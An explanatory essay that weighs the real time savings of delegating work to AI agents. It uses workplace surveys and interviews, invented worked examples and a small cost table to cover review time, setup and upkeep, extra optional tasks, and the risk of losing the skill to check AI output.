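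The interviews describe what companies did with the gains, but they don't measure hours saved. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that where people described a clear benefit, 55% of uses increased the company's output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave employees more rest. AI may still have saved a lot of time that companies used for more work. Employees may also hide the time they save. One executive found that staff wouldn't disclose that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

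Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double its reviewers' speed. Some finished a review in two minutes, while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to encourage faster work. The faster reviewers may be more efficient, or they may be missing errors. In the invented example, cutting the review from 15 minutes to three would save 12 minutes. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes, raising the chance of missing one by about two percentage points would cancel that saving.

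Delegation can also move work to other people. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-generated instructions that an employee sent to the IT team. If someone saves 20 minutes by having an agent write an email to ten colleagues, but each of them needs three extra minutes to understand it, the company loses ten minutes overall.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the study also found agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. That figure doesn't show how much time people lost, since they could do other work while an agent waited. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic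 and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Managing agents takes time. The share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Employees also produced more as they adopted new tools, with more sales per representative and more contracts processed, so the effort may have been worthwhile. But Anthropic is an unusual workplace, and most offices have far fewer people who can repair an agent.

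### Setup and upkeep

For recurring tasks, someone also has to spend time setting up the automation and keeping it working. *I Hired an AI to Do My Chores* (Cheng, 2026) describes how Cheng set up the personal agent OpenClaw to handle jobs such as freeing up cloud storage, changing leaked passwords and sorting out a medical bill, but ended up maintaining the agent instead.

The product head interviewed by Asplund had a similar experience on a larger scale. Setup and repairs took up 14% of the chats, but may have taken a larger or smaller share of the time. The product head compares automations to software because they need testing and refinement. Some of this work was experimentation, which someone with two or three simple automations could avoid.

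Recurring work is the usual case for automation, but whether it repays the setup time depends on how often the job runs. Suppose the 90-minute task takes four hours to automate and an hour a month to maintain. Each run reuses the same briefing, so it takes 42 minutes instead of 52 and saves 48 of the original 90. These numbers are also invented, including the 600 minutes lost to a missed error.

| Schedule | Time saved on runs in the first year | Setup and upkeep | Result |
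|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2,496 minutes | 960 minutes | About 26 hours saved |
| Monthly | 576 minutes | 960 minutes | About 6 hours lost |

The monthly automation never recovers the time spent setting it up, because a month's upkeep takes longer than each run saves. Simpler automations do better. A script that merges files in one folder may run for months without attention, while a workflow that depends on several logins can break at any time.

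Buying software can also be cheaper than maintaining your own. One of Anthropic's interviewees, the operations director of a law firm, wanted to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea because existing software cost $30–100 a month and the firm would have had to maintain its own version. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, two hours of repairs a month would cost as much as the most expensive subscription.

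### Chores that nobody would have done

People also automate tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a survey of Anthropic employees, such tasks, including optional dashboards, made up 27% of the work they did with Claude. They reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more.

Delegating a task that the person would otherwise have skipped takes time instead of saving it. Suppose 27 of every 100 delegated tasks are extra tasks like this, and each takes 52 minutes, as in the first example. The other 73 save 38 minutes each. The total saving then falls from 3,800 minutes to about 1,370, or roughly 14 minutes per task.

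The extra work can still be worth doing if the result justifies the time it takes. Changing leaked passwords is useful even if their owner had put it off for years, but spending 52 minutes on a dashboard that nobody opens is a waste.

### Losing the ability to check

Someone who stops doing a task may become worse at checking it. Review would then take longer or miss more errors, and the savings would shrink even if the agent stayed the same. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that engineers worried about this because supervising Claude requires the technical skills they were practicing less. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a lawyer who uses AI to review contracts feared losing the ability to read unaided.

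In a 2026 Anthropic survey, most users reported gains in learning as well as productivity, although there were also concerns about losing skills (Free Press Journal, *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains*, 2026). Both could be true, since a person can learn a new subject while getting worse at an old one. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic and reflects what people believe about their own skills. Testing how well people check work before and after months of delegation would provide stronger evidence.

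Practice may matter less for some kinds of checking. In one study of spreadsheet inspection, people with more spreadsheet experience found no more errors than others. An accountant who no longer types receipts can still know the company's expense rules and recognize a wrong category. The risk of losing the ability to check is greater when doing the task and checking it use the same skill, as with reading a contract closely.

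Checking is also harder for people who never learned the task. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* reports that less experienced workers saved more time. However, they are usually less able to recognize a bad result. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews found that AI could write some first drafts that junior lawyers used to write, and it now has junior and senior lawyers review and revise those drafts together. The time senior lawyers spend on this should be subtracted from the time that delegation saves.

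People who already know a task can keep in practice by occasionally doing it by hand. In the first example, doing one task in ten by hand would add 38 minutes, or about four minutes per task averaged over all ten. It would also show whether the task still takes 90 minutes without the agent.
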